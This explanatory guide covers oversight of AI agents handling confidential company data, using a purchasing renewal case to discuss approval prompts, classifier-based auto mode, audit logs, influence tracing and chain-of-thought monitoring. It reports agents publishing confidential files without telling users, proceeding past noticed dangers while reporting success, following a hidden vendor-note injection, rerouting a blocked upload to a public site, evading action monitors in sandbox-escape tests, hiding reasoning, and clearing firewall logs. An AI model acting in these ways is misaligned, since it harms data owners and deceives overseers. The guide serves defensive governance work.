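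### What the person needs to see

Suppose the prompt reads only "Send email to supplier?" The officer asked for that email, so they are likely to approve it, even if the text reveals the maximum price. To judge the request, the officer needs to see the exact address, the full text and any attachments. They also need time to read them and enough knowledge to recognise the price as confidential. A colleague covering for the officer's holiday may not recognise this if they haven't seen the memo.

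Even an exact description of an action can be useless to the person approving it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports about agents working with files, and in 31 of them the approval prompt showed a command but not what it would do. The command "python3 setup.py", for example, looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains.

An attachment can hide the problem too. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile invoices and send the outside auditor "summary totals only". A hidden instruction in a vendor's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is unremarkable, so only someone who knows how the agent made the file could tell that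 sending it would break the user's instruction.

The researchers had 80 volunteers approve or refuse 12 requests each, half of them harmful. Each volunteer worked with one of four kinds of prompt.

| What the prompt showed | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the call as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
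| Those details, the user's original instruction and a log of every step | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, reorganised around one sentence on the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. The summary sentence may have helped further, but the study was too small to be sure. After adjustment, the plausible range for its effect ran from 19.7 percentage points fewer harmful approvals to 3.8 points more. When the harm depended on a chain of several steps, volunteers approved 7 of 30 such requests with or without the summary sentence.

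Even with the best prompt, people approved about a quarter of the harmful requests in a 20-minute session where half the requests were harmful. An employee who sees a harmful request once every two weeks, in the middle of other work, will probably do worse.

### When the agent chooses whether to ask

A good approval prompt doesn't help if the agent acts without showing it. In November 2026, the data security company Cyberhaven tested how agents behave when they can publish material themselves. Business Quarter's *AI agents disclose confidential corporate information* (2026) reports that five AI models ran 100 tasks in a simulated marketing department. The agents had to prepare and publish a report on six months of product performance, using sources that included board papers and customer data. The sensitive documents were identified as confidential.

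The agents published confidential information in 87 of the 100 runs. The three open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, did so in 57 of their 60 runs, and in 16 of those they published entire confidential files. The other two models disclosed confidential information in 30 of their 40 runs. The agents often recognised that the material was confidential and published it anyway.

In 69 of the 87 runs, the agent never mentioned the confidential material to the user. In 54, it published before the user had replied. So a user who relied on the agent to point out the problem could have stopped at most 18 of the disclosures, and one who insisted on reading everything before publication could have stopped at most 33.

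The experiment can't show how many disclosures an attentive user would have stopped, because the simulated user always told the agent to use its own judgement. It also tested only one task, publishing something, in one invented company, so 87% isn't a general disclosure rate. The researchers classified the runs automatically and had people check 29. The reviewers confirmed a disclosure in all 29 but agreed with the automatic classification in 26.

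Cyberhaven (2026) had launched a product for securing agents' data on 5 November, so it had a commercial reason to publicise a high figure. The experiment didn't include the product, so the results aren't evidence that the product works.

Researchers without that interest have found similar behaviour. *SEAM* (2026) tested agents on tasks where a fact on one screen made an action on a later screen dangerous, such as booking an MRI scan for a patient with a pacemaker. For several models, in 50% to 87% of the runs that ended in harm, the agent wrote down the danger, went ahead anyway and reported success without telling the user. An instruction to "ask if anything looks sensitive" would rely on the agent to raise the danger with the user, which these agents failed to do. The software around the agent therefore has to stop the action and ask the user, even when the model does not flag it.

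### What people do with the prompts they get

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic's earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gave 93%. These figures don't prove that people are careless, because if one prompt in 500 were harmful, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99.8% of them.

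Planting a harmful request is a better test. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research firm and, partway through each coding session, replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers had less to lose than real developers because they weren't working on their own projects, but knowing that they were being evaluated might have made them more careful. Anthropic was also comparing people with its own automatic alternative, so an independent repeat would be valuable.

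Records of real work support the same conclusion. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code written by AI agents. As reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22% fewer comments on particular lines. Approval of code written by people fell over the same period in the same projects, and the agents' changes didn't get smaller. Some reviewers may have learned which changes they could safely approve with little checking, but the pattern also fits approval fatigue, in which people stop reading because there is too much to read.

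Many users get rid of approval prompts. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 participants said they chose "Always Allow" just to dismiss a prompt, and only three said they read prompts carefully. By June 2026, nearly half the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let the agent run practically any command, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks turned off. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval may reflect habit or pressure to deliver, not growing trust. Software that learns from past approvals could therefore start allowing things the user never considered.

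### What a habit of accepting costs

If a reviewer gets 50 prompts a day and one in 500 is harmful, a harmful prompt arrives about every ten working days, or 25 times in a year of 250 working days.

Now suppose the reviewer accepts 90% of prompts out of habit and judges the other 10% perfectly. The reviewer then has a 10% chance of catching any particular harmful prompt. Over the year, the reviewer catches two or three and approves the other 22 or so. The chance of approving at least one of the first two, which arrive within about a month, is 1 − 0.1² = 99%. At the 13.6% rate in Anthropic's test, the reviewer would catch three or four a year.

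In Hossain and colleagues' study, the median time spent on the most informative prompt was 33 seconds. At that rate, 50 prompts a day would take 28 minutes. Five would take less than three minutes, and a reviewer might actually read them. But if software removed 45 of the 50 at random, 90% of the harmful actions would go ahead without a prompt, which is as bad as a reviewer approving prompts out of habit. Cutting the number of prompts helps only if the software keeps the ones for harmful actions.

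### Letting a classifier answer instead

Anthropic addresses this with Claude Code's auto mode, in which a second AI model, called a classifier, decides most requests. Auto mode became the default for new sessions on individual and team plans in August 2026, and in October Anthropic announced the same default for most of its Claude apps.

The classifier doesn't check file reads or edits to files inside the project folder. Other actions first go through a fast yes-or-no filter that errs towards blocking. If the filter flags an action, the classifier reasons about it at greater length before deciding. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or anything the agent has read. Text on a web page therefore can't reach the classifier directly, and the agent can't argue for approval. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives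 the reason and looks for a safer approach.

The published error rates vary widely with the test:

| Test | Harmful actions the classifier missed |
|---|---|
| 52 real cases of an agent overstepping, early version | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out, early version | 5.7% |
| 1,053 planted dangerous commands | 11% |
| Apollo Research's artificial attacks, after improvements | 7% |
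| 128 ambiguous requests to change computer systems | 81% |

The first four rows come from Anthropic's reports, and the last comes from an outside stress test described in Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*. Many of the risky changes in that test were file edits, which never reached the classifier. The test's scenarios were deliberately unclear, while the planted commands were plainly dangerous, so neither figure predicts how the classifier would perform in an ordinary office. wunderwuzzi's targeted attack also got past auto mode in most of its few attempts.

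The early version wrongly blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions, so it interrupted people far less than prompts do. When it missed a dangerous action, it had usually detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. A request to "clean up" some work, for example, doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the work's history.

The classifier was clearly better than the testers at stopping obvious dangers. It blocked 89.0% of the planted commands, and the testers refused only six that it would have allowed. Requiring both to approve each command would have raised the share stopped to only 89.6%, and people would still have had to answer all the approval prompts.

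In the purchasing officer's case, if the classifier can't read what the agent has read, it can't detect that a figure in the email came from the memo. The figure might look like any other number in a negotiation, but the officer would recognise it at once. Anthropic itself says that auto mode doesn't replace careful human review where the stakes are high.

### Fewer prompts or more?

The argument for fewer approval prompts is that people stop reading them. In 80 of the 290 file reports, users had approved everything automatically, and some said the alternative was answering hundreds of prompts in a session. Attackers can also exploit this. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) simulated an attacker who floods a reviewer with requests until one gets through. The attack always worked against one kind of simulated reviewer, and worked 45% to 60% of the time when the software limited the number of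 requests.

Other controls can safely remove some approval prompts. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites an Anthropic figure that confining commands to a sandbox cut Claude Code's prompts by 84%. Prudentia's planning also reduced requests for approval.

Those who want more prompts can argue that without one, nobody may look at what an agent is about to do. Someone needed to ask "publish this where anyone can see it?" before agents posted 13,000 internal screenshots on GitHub, a case Markovic reported. Some evidence also suggests that supervision helps. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people did eight online tasks alone and eight while overseeing OpenAI's Operator agent. According to a summary by Hossain and colleagues, overseeing the agent helped people avoid manipulative web pages but narrowed their attention and added mental effort.

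Among sessions that its safety system had flagged, Anthropic found serious harm that the user hadn't asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, and the two groups may have been doing different work, so these figures can't establish which mode is safer.

The evidence supports asking people for approval only a few times and showing them a lot each time. People seem to engage when the question is worth their time. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it proposes, compared with 3% of individual requests. But approving a plan doesn't replace checking the final email. The officer could reasonably approve the plan "Send the supplier our questions" before the agent had written any of the email.

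### Rules for the renewal

*Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends deciding explicitly how people will oversee each kind of action, and asking for confirmation when an action is irreversible, ambiguous or outside the usual scope. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes similar controls in Operator, which asks the user before taking actions with real-world consequences, requires the user to watch on sensitive sites such as email, and refuses some high-risk tasks.

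For the purchasing agent, the company could write:

| Action | Rule |
|---|---|
| Read the offer, the contract folder or the supplier's price page | No prompt |
| Write a draft | No prompt |
| Send an email to the supplier | The officer approves the address, text and attachments |
| Write to a new address | The officer first confirms the address by phone |
| Release anything from a company-only document | The document's owner decides, and the officer can't |
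| Delete or change the contract | Blocked, because the task doesn't need it |

The renewal then produces one prompt if the agent sends all its questions together. The officer shouldn't be able to click "always allow" on it, because that would remove the only check on the text. A standing permission to read the contract folder is much safer because it covers only that folder. *Options, Not Clicks* tested a system that puts this kind of limit on every "always allow".

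Software outside the model should build the prompt from the call that will run. If the agent writes its own description, it can leave out the attachment by mistake or because it is following a hidden instruction. According to the Singapore report, Google DeepMind expects attackers to use harmless-looking summaries in this way. Any summary from a monitoring program should link to the records behind it, since the monitor can be wrong too. Hossain and colleagues' monitor detected 89.2% of 120 harmful requests, so about one in nine would have reached the reviewer without a warning. Salerno and colleagues suggest that prompts also show whether the action can be undone, so a prompt for an email to a supplier would mark it as irreversible.

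If nobody answers the approval request, the email should stay a draft. When Claude Code runs with no one to ask and its classifier keeps blocking it, the program ends the session. For an office task, the company can name a deputy who knows what is confidential, and let the request expire after a day. Approvals also need an expiry date. Zhou and Zhang point out that a change of contact or a withdrawn approval can make a queued message invalid. If the agent changes even one word or attachment after the officer approves the email, the software should request approval again.

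A refusal also has to cover other routes to the same result. Salerno and colleagues note that agents tend to look for another way when someone turns them down. At Anthropic, Claude once failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead, but auto mode blocked the attempt. If the officer refuses to send a paragraph by email, the agent shouldn't be able to paste it into a page the supplier can open.

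## Keeping an audit trail that can answer questions

Suppose that two weeks after the agent's email, the supplier makes a new offer just below the most the company will pay. The finance director wants to know whether the agent gave the figure away. An audit log is a record of what an agent read, did and sent, and on whose authority. An investigator would need it to answer five questions:

1. What did the agent read?
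2. How much of that reached the model?
3. What left the company, and who received it?
4. Who authorised it?
5. Which source influenced what the agent did?

The first two questions can have different answers. A tool may open a long file and pass on only the first page, and a search may show the model an extract from the memo even though the agent never opens the file.

### What ordinary records leave out

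Most companies already have some relevant records. What they contain varies by product, but typically an investigator would find this:

| Question | Chat transcript | File access log | Mail server log |
|---|---|---|---|
| What did the agent read? | Only what it mentioned | Files opened, often under the officer's name | Nothing |
| What reached the model? | What the officer typed or attached | Nothing | Nothing |
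| What left, and to whom? | What the agent reported sending | Nothing | Emails, but not web requests |
| Who authorised it? | The officer's first request | Whose access the agent used | Which account sent the email |
| Which source influenced it? | The agent's own explanation | Nothing | Nothing |

The investigator could match the records by time. If the officer's account opened the memo at 10:04 and emailed the supplier at 10:15, the agent might have read the memo before writing the email. But the officer might equally have opened the memo to prepare for a phone call.

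### What to record

The program that runs the agent's tool calls should write the log, because the model can leave things out. Each call gets one entry, including calls that failed or that a rule blocked. A blocked attempt to open payroll records may be the first sign of a prompt injection.

| Field | What it should contain |
|---|---|
| User | The person the agent is working for |
| Agent identity | The agent's own account, and the version of the model |
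| Task | A task number and the user's request, word for word |
| Tool call | The tool, its arguments and the time |
| Item read | Its location, version and label |
| Passed to the model | All of the item, part of it or none |
| Destination | The exact email or web address |
| Approval | Who approved the call, when, and what the prompt displayed |
| Policy version | The rules in force at that moment |
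| Outcome | Done, failed or blocked, and by which rule |

The policy version matters because rules change. If the company bars agents from the memo's folder in June, an investigator looking at a read from May needs to know that the agent broke no rule at the time.

The program can store a hash of the message the officer approved and a hash of the message it sent to the supplier. A hash is a short code calculated from a text, and changing even one character produces a different code. If the two hashes match, the supplier received exactly what the officer approved.

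Saving the model's whole context at every step would waste space, because each context repeats the one before. If each of 40 steps adds the same amount of text, saving every context takes 1 + 2 + … + 40 = 820 units of storage, while saving only what each step added takes 40. The program should also record when it shortens the context, which Codex does when the context nears its limit, because the model may then no longer have the full text of a file it received earlier.

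### The log for the renewal

Suppose the company has given the agent access only to the email thread, the contract folder and the supplier's website, but a colleague has saved a copy of the memo in that folder. Every entry below has the same user (the purchasing officer), agent (the purchasing agent's own account), task (R-118, with the officer's request) and policy version (7).

| No. | Time | Tool call | Item and label | Passed to the model | Destination | Outcome |
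|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10:02 | Open email thread | Offer; company and supplier | All | – | Done |
| 2 | 10:03 | List contract folder | Five file names; company only | All | – | Done |
| 3 | 10:03 | Open contract.pdf | Contract; company and supplier | All | – | Done |
| 4 | 10:04 | Open limits.docx | Memo; company only | All | – | Done, under the folder permission |
| 5 | 10:06 | Fetch price page | Price page; public | All | Supplier's website | Done |
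| 6 | 10:14 | Send email, hash 4c1e | Draft; no label | – | Supplier's address | Officer approved 4c1e after 9 seconds |

Entry 4 shows that the agent read the memo. The investigator can open the stored email and look for the maximum price. If the price is there, the agent disclosed it and the officer approved the disclosure, probably without reading closely. If it isn't, the investigator should check the full web address requested in entry 5, because the agent made that request after reading the memo.

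The hard case is an email in which the model wrote that the company "could stretch a little beyond your current figure". The log proves that the model had the memo at the time, but not that the memo prompted the sentence, since a buyer who had never seen the memo might write the same thing.

### Tracing what influenced an action

*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews 71 works on recording and explaining what agents do. It distinguishes what happened during a run, what influenced the result, and what evidence supports that result. If the agent reads on the price page that the supplier is the cheapest on the market and repeats this to the officer, the page influenced the answer but doesn't support it. A false entry in the agent's memory can likewise cause an action without justifying it.

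Wang and colleagues keep these apart by representing a run as a graph whose points are either items, such as documents and emails, or steps, such as tool calls. Each link has a type, so "the agent read this before writing" differs from "this backs up the claim". None of the benchmarks they catalogued tests the whole chain from source to outcome, so a vendor that advertises complete tracing can't yet cite a standard test of it.

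#### How NeuroTaint looks for influence

Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Ghost in the Agent*, describe NeuroTaint, a program that examines logs after a run. It looks for text that an agent has reworded, for sources that changed a decision without being quoted, and for material that passed through memory from one session to another. A company first lists which tools count as sources and which as sinks. For each call to a sink, NeuroTaint works through these checks:

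1. It looks for a unique code that it attached to the source when the agent read it. If the code turns up in an outgoing email, the agent copied from that source.
2. It measures how much of the wording the two texts share.
3. It converts both texts into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and compares those, which can catch a paraphrase.
4. It repeats the comparison on short passages of the source, in case one relevant paragraph is buried in a long page.
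5. If it still finds no match, it replaces the source with neutral text, such as "No relevant information found", and asks a model whether the agent would still have made the same call.

The fifth check is for content that influences an agent's action without any of its wording appearing in that action. In one example, a web page claims that a compliance rule requires agents to submit their results to an outside address. The agent sends its ordinary research results there. Nothing in those results resembles the page, but the agent wouldn't have sent them without it.

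Cai and colleagues tested NeuroTaint on 400 scenarios across 20 agent frameworks. In half of them, untrusted material was meant to reach or influence a sink. NeuroTaint found 187 of those 200 flows (93.5% recall) and raised 16 false alarms on the other 200 scenarios, so 92.1% of its alarms were right (its precision). FIDES, the label-tracking system from Microsoft researchers, missed 92 flows and raised 106 false alarms. But FIDES is built to block calls during a run, and NeuroTaint's developers designed the test around the kinds of flow that NeuroTaint is designed to detect.

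In ten of the 13 misses, the meaning had faded through repeated rewording or storage in memory. In the other three, the source had changed a decision and left little trace in the call. Most false alarms came from texts that only shared a topic, or from facts the model could have known anyway. An investigator should expect false alarms with the renewal, because the offer, the contract, the memo and the email are all about the same prices.

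False alarms would also make up a larger share of flags in everyday use. Suppose one outgoing email in 100 contains information from a source it shouldn't, and the error rates stay the same. Out of 10,000 emails, NeuroTaint would correctly flag about 94 and wrongly flag about 792, so only around one flag in ten would be right. The test included deliberately confusing cases, so the real false alarm rate could be lower. Even so, NeuroTaint suits an investigator with one suspicious email better than a security team that wants to scan everything.

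A second model can help separate real flows from false alarms. When Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed the 203 flagged scenarios, it dismissed all 16 false alarms, but also 8 of the 187 real flows.

The main results came from agents running on GPT-4.1 mini, an old and inexpensive model. When the agents ran on Opus 4.6, NeuroTaint's recall fell to 54.7%. Stronger models stopped some attacks before anything reached a sink. Those scenarios still counted as flows to find, so the lower figure doesn't measure how many real flows NeuroTaint missed.

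### Why the agent's own explanation is weak evidence

The investigator could ask the agent why it wrote the sentence about stretching. The model would generate a new, plausible explanation that may not match what happened, like the refund agent's record that it had kept a customer's risk flags private.

Many models also write out their reasoning as they work, which engineers call a chain of thought. It is better evidence than a later explanation because it comes before the action, but it can be incomplete. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* gave some reassurance that models couldn't easily shape this text. That December, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor were weakening. Some were weakening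 faster than AISI had expected, according to its technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026).

*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网科技, says that GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems without writing any working that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with a limit of about six minutes for previously tested models. A model that can reason this much without writing it down could also weigh up the memo without mentioning it. Recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, but they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. The institute gave no figures on how often models do this in ordinary use.

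Jeffrey Wang, Aiden Low and colleagues at OpenAI report similar findings in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026). Better basic training improves what models can do without written reasoning, and some later training can increase their control over what they write. The researchers call these measures imperfect but expect models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they grow more intelligent.

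A log that records only actions has limits too. AISI asked models to escape from simulated sandboxes while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without an alert in 45% of the runs where it tried, against less than 15% for earlier models. It refused in 64% of runs, so it escaped without an alert in about 16% of all runs. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards off. The monitor caught almost every escape that needed the most complex actions.

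If the provider supplies the agent's written reasoning, it is worth keeping for leads. An investigator who found a line such as "the memo gives our limit, so I can offer a little more" would know where to look, but the absence of such a line would prove very little.

### How audit trails fail

#### Actions under the wrong name

If the agent uses the officer's access, the log may record the officer as opening a file they never saw. Microsoft 365 Copilot avoids this by logging its reads as a separate event type, "CopilotInteraction", instead of "FileAccessed", which is used when a person opens a file. Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won't Tell You* describes this as the right design. But an investigator who searches only for "FileAccessed" events would miss everything Copilot read.

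#### Reads that leave no entry

In July 2025, a researcher at Pistachio, a security training company, found that Copilot could read a file without the audit log recording it. This happened when a user asked for a summary of the file and told Copilot not to link to it. An employee about to join a competitor could have used this to read files unnoticed. It could also happen by accident, which is how the researcher discovered it.

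Office 365 IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) describes the fault more narrowly, as details missing from the audit events for SharePoint files. On either account, an investigator couldn't rely on the log to show which file Copilot had used.

Microsoft told the researcher that a full fix would arrive on 17 August and that customers wouldn't have to do anything. It rated the flaw "important" but had no plans to tell customers, and heise's *AI assistant* also reported that the company informed neither those affected nor the public. Pistachio adds that the chief technology officer of the security firm Zenity had reported the same problem a year earlier. The fix couldn't restore log entries that Copilot had never written, so when a company investigates a leak from before 17 August, a missing entry doesn't prove that nobody used Copilot to read the file.

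Changes to an agent can also go unrecorded. Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) found that Microsoft's tool for building agents had failed to log some actions by administrators from at least 29 August to 25 September 2025. These included actions that affected who could use an agent, how users signed in and what the agent logged. Microsoft fixed this by 5 October, but logging for two of the four event types later became unreliable again and still was in March 2026. Microsoft (2025) separately announced that the Microsoft 365 audit log would begin recording when administrators deploy or update Copilot agents or change their settings.

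A company can look for gaps in an agent's log by comparing it with an independent record, such as the file store's access log. If the file store recorded 12 reads by the agent's account and the agent's log has 11, the agent's log is missing one. This works only if the agent has its own account.

#### Logs the agent can change

An agent with broad access may be able to delete the evidence. In an example from the Five Eyes guidance, an update agent cleared the firewall logs for an insider. So an agent's account should have no access to its audit log. The program that runs the tool calls should send each entry to a separate system that accepts new entries but doesn't allow changes to existing ones.

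The company can also chain the entries by giving each entry *eₙ* a hash *hₙ* = *H*(*hₙ₋₁*, *eₙ*), where *H* is the hash function and *hₙ₋₁* is the previous entry's hash. If someone deletes the memo from entry 4, its hash no longer matches, and neither do the hashes of entries 5 and 6. Someone who controls the whole log could recalculate every hash, so the company needs to keep a copy of the latest one somewhere else. Chaining can reveal a changed entry but not one that the program never wrote. Wang and colleagues found few systems with any reported protection of this kind.

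#### Records that nobody reads in time

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic had set the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists submitting a sensitive form on a real website among the behaviours it found.

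CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) reports that Anthropic told the police about the false tip on 7 October. That was 81 days after the model sent it. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved* (2026) reports that the police hadn't known about it. They then found it in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to an investigator. The harm was small, but the record had existed since July and nobody had recognised what it was.

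Searching old logs can also miss things. In August, Anthropic discovered that its first review of the hacking tests in which Claude had reached real systems had overlooked a set of records from tests with internet access. Those records contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the much wider search that followed. Software scanned about 481 million records for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that the software flagged. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

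In a follow-up letter to Anthropic, US Representative Casar's office asked whether anyone had collected the network logs from those tests and who was responsible for reviewing them. A company should be able to answer the same questions about its own agents. For the renewal, a daily list of every task in which an agent read a company-only item and then contacted an outsider would be enough. Task R-118 would have been on the list the next morning, two weeks before the supplier's new offer.

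### What a full log costs

If the company logs everything the model received, the log will hold a second copy of the memo, including the maximum price, which the people who run the log may not have permission to see. The log would also attract thieves, because it would collect the most sensitive parts of many documents in one system.

The company can reduce this risk by storing a reference to each document, with its version and hash, instead of the text. An investigator with permission can then open the original, as long as the file store keeps old versions. The company needs to keep outgoing emails and web requests in full, because it may have no other copy. Software should remove passwords and access keys before writing any entry, since an investigator rarely needs them.

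Leaving out text makes it harder to trace influence. NeuroTaint needs the full log, including tool results and the model's written reasoning. One reasonable compromise is to keep different parts of the log for different periods:

| Part of the log | How long to keep it | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Entries without document text | Two years | The security team |
| Outgoing emails and web requests | One year | An investigator with an open case |
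| Everything the model received | 30 days, or until a case closes | An investigator, with the document owner's agreement |

The retention periods are a matter of judgement, but they should allow for late discovery. Anthropic found the January incident in August, so a company that deleted its records after six months would have had none left to examine. The records in the first row cost the least to keep and would still show that the agent had read the memo.

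The log also records the officer's work, including every request they made, when they made it, and the nine seconds they took to approve the email. A manager could use this to rank buyers by speed, which would encourage them to approve faster and read less. The company should tell staff what it records and use the log only for security, fault-finding and investigations. It should also record who opens the log. In many European countries, an employer may have to consult staff representatives before introducing this kind of logging.

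### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act requires "high-risk" systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. These systems include AI for uses that the law lists, such as choosing job applicants, evaluating employees or assessing a person's credit, and some AI in products that EU safety law already covers. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor how the system is working. The system's supplier and the organisation that uses it must each keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless another law says otherwise.

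These duties were due to apply to the listed uses from 2 August 2026. Amendments agreed in 2026 postponed that date to 2 December 2027, and the date for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028.

The purchasing agent probably isn't high-risk, because it compares a supplier's prices, so the Act's logging rules wouldn't apply to it even after those dates. Data protection law still covers the personal data in its log. But the company could accidentally bring itself under the Act's rules if it used another AI system to evaluate its buyers' performance from the log, because the Act lists that use as high-risk.

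For most high-risk systems, the Act states what the logs are for but does not specify the exact fields. A supplier could therefore meet the duty with a log that omits details an investigator would want, such as the text of an approval prompt. Before signing, a company buying an agent should ask to see the log of a sample task and check whether the entries show which files the agent opened.

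## Rewriting the rules and testing that they hold

The officer in task R-118 followed the company's policy, but the agent still read the memo. To fix the policy, the company has to assign each duty to someone who can perform it, back the duty with a control, and test the control.

### Giving each duty to someone who can perform it

The officer can't limit what a connector retrieves, and an administrator can't judge whether a sentence gives too much away to a supplier. The company can divide the work like this:

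| Person | What they know or control | Duties for the renewal |
|---|---|---|
| Employee | The purpose of the task, and what a good email looks like | Describe the task, read the email before it goes, report anything odd |
| Agent's owner, a named manager | Which data and recipients the work needs | Approve the folder, the email thread and the recipient; review the log |
| Administrator | Accounts, connectors and network settings | Enforce those limits, revoke access, protect the log |
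| Vendor that supplies the agent | The product's code, and its own copies of the data | Announce new tools, supply logs, keep to the terms on training and retention |

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), divides duties similarly. Senior managers decide what agents may be used for and which data they may access. Product teams test and monitor the agents, security teams set the basic safeguards, and users follow the usage rules and report problems.

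A company that buys an agent is still accountable for it. IMDA therefore advises buyers to check the contract's security and confidentiality terms, and whether the product offers access keys with narrow permissions and a log of tool calls. If the product lacks these features, the buyer can look for another or keep sensitive data away from this one.

### Four clauses, before and after

| Before | After | Control | Who is responsible | Evidence that it works |
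|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do not enter confidential data into AI tools. | An agent may read only the labelled sources approved for its task, and may send data only to recipients the label allows. | A separate account with narrow access, and a label check on everything that leaves | The owner approves the lists and the administrator enforces them | Attempts to open the memo, or to send a test file to a stranger, fail |
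| Check AI output before using it. | An agent may draft a message to an outsider, but only an employee who has seen the address, full text and attachments may release it. | An approval step outside the model | The employee approves and the administrator keeps the step switched on | The sent message matches the approved one, and staff catch planted errors |
| Use only approved AI tools. | An agent may run only if it is on the register, with the connectors and tools listed there. New tools stay off until the owner approves them. | A register that the sign-in system checks | The administrator, with notice of changes from the vendor | The register matches the agents that are actually running |
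| Do not leave confidential data in AI tools. | An agent's access and working memory end with its task. | Expiring access, memory off, and a fresh environment for each task | The administrator, and the vendor for its own copies | A drill shows that the agent can read nothing after the cut-off |

The first rewrite replaces a judgement about 60,000 items with two facts that software can check: the source's label and the recipient's identity. The old sentence can stay alongside the new one. A company without label-tracking software can still enforce much of the new clause with a separate account, a fixed list of recipients and the approval step.

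Under the second clause, the system's designers or operators, not the agent, decide whether it must ask, as the Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies recommend. For the third, the agencies recommend periodically comparing the register with the live agents and refusing access to any agent or key that isn't registered.

The last column matters most because without it the company can't tell whether a rule works. Signatures from every employee would show that they had received the policy, but not that the agent couldn't reach the memo.

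### What published rules for agents require

The University of Vermont's *Agentic AI Guidance*, updated in August 2026, tells users to treat an agent's actions as their own, which makes clear who is responsible for a mistake. But users must also review the agent's work "before, during, and after" it runs, which is hard when an agent makes hundreds of tool calls. The guidance also keeps a "do not enter" rule for confidential data in unapproved tools, which works for data that users type in themselves.

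Vermont's checklist of seven questions is better suited to agents. One question is what data the agent can reach, and the university tells users to assume it can reach whatever their account can unless a technical limit prevents this. Another is whether a person will review important actions, and the university requires such review for messages to outsiders. An employee can answer both questions before starting. The university has also published technical settings for one agent, Claude Code, with more to follow as it approves other tools.

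The data rules in Australia's addendum bar an agency from taking an agent beyond early design or experiments until the agency has confirmed that its data governance and security suit the agent's level of autonomy. The addendum also suggests keeping security classifications attached to data that one agent passes to another. The Digital Transformation Agency wants people to be able to halt an agent, restore the last safe state and shut the agent down securely. For routine oversight, its example is agents that run on their own while people watch and step in when needed.

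That model wouldn't protect the memo, because someone watching might not see the email until it was being sent. Singapore's framework recommends approval before irreversible actions, including sending communications. It also advises companies to audit whether their approvals still work. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) reports that IMDA added practices in May 2026 addressing third-party agents and automation bias, the tendency to trust a system too much because it has usually been right.

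| | Vermont | Australia | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main audience | People who use agents at the university | Government agencies that build or run agents | Organisations that build or buy agents |
| Sensitive data | Only in approved tools, with the least access | Only after the agency has confirmed governance and security | Limit access, then decide whether the remaining risk is tolerable |
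| Message to an outsider | A person reviews it first | Defined approval points, which the agency chooses | A person approves it first |
| Biggest gap for the renewal | Relies heavily on the user | An employee wouldn't learn from it what to do | Leaves the company to write the actual limits |

A company could adopt Vermont's checklist, Australia's condition on data and Singapore's division of duties, but it would still have to name the folder, the recipient and the person who approves the email.

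### Whether agents should handle sensitive data at all

In May 2026, the Five Eyes agencies advised organisations to use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". They also suggested considering simpler options, such as dropping a low-value process instead of automating it. On a strict reading, their advice rules out using an agent for the renewal, because the contract is confidential.

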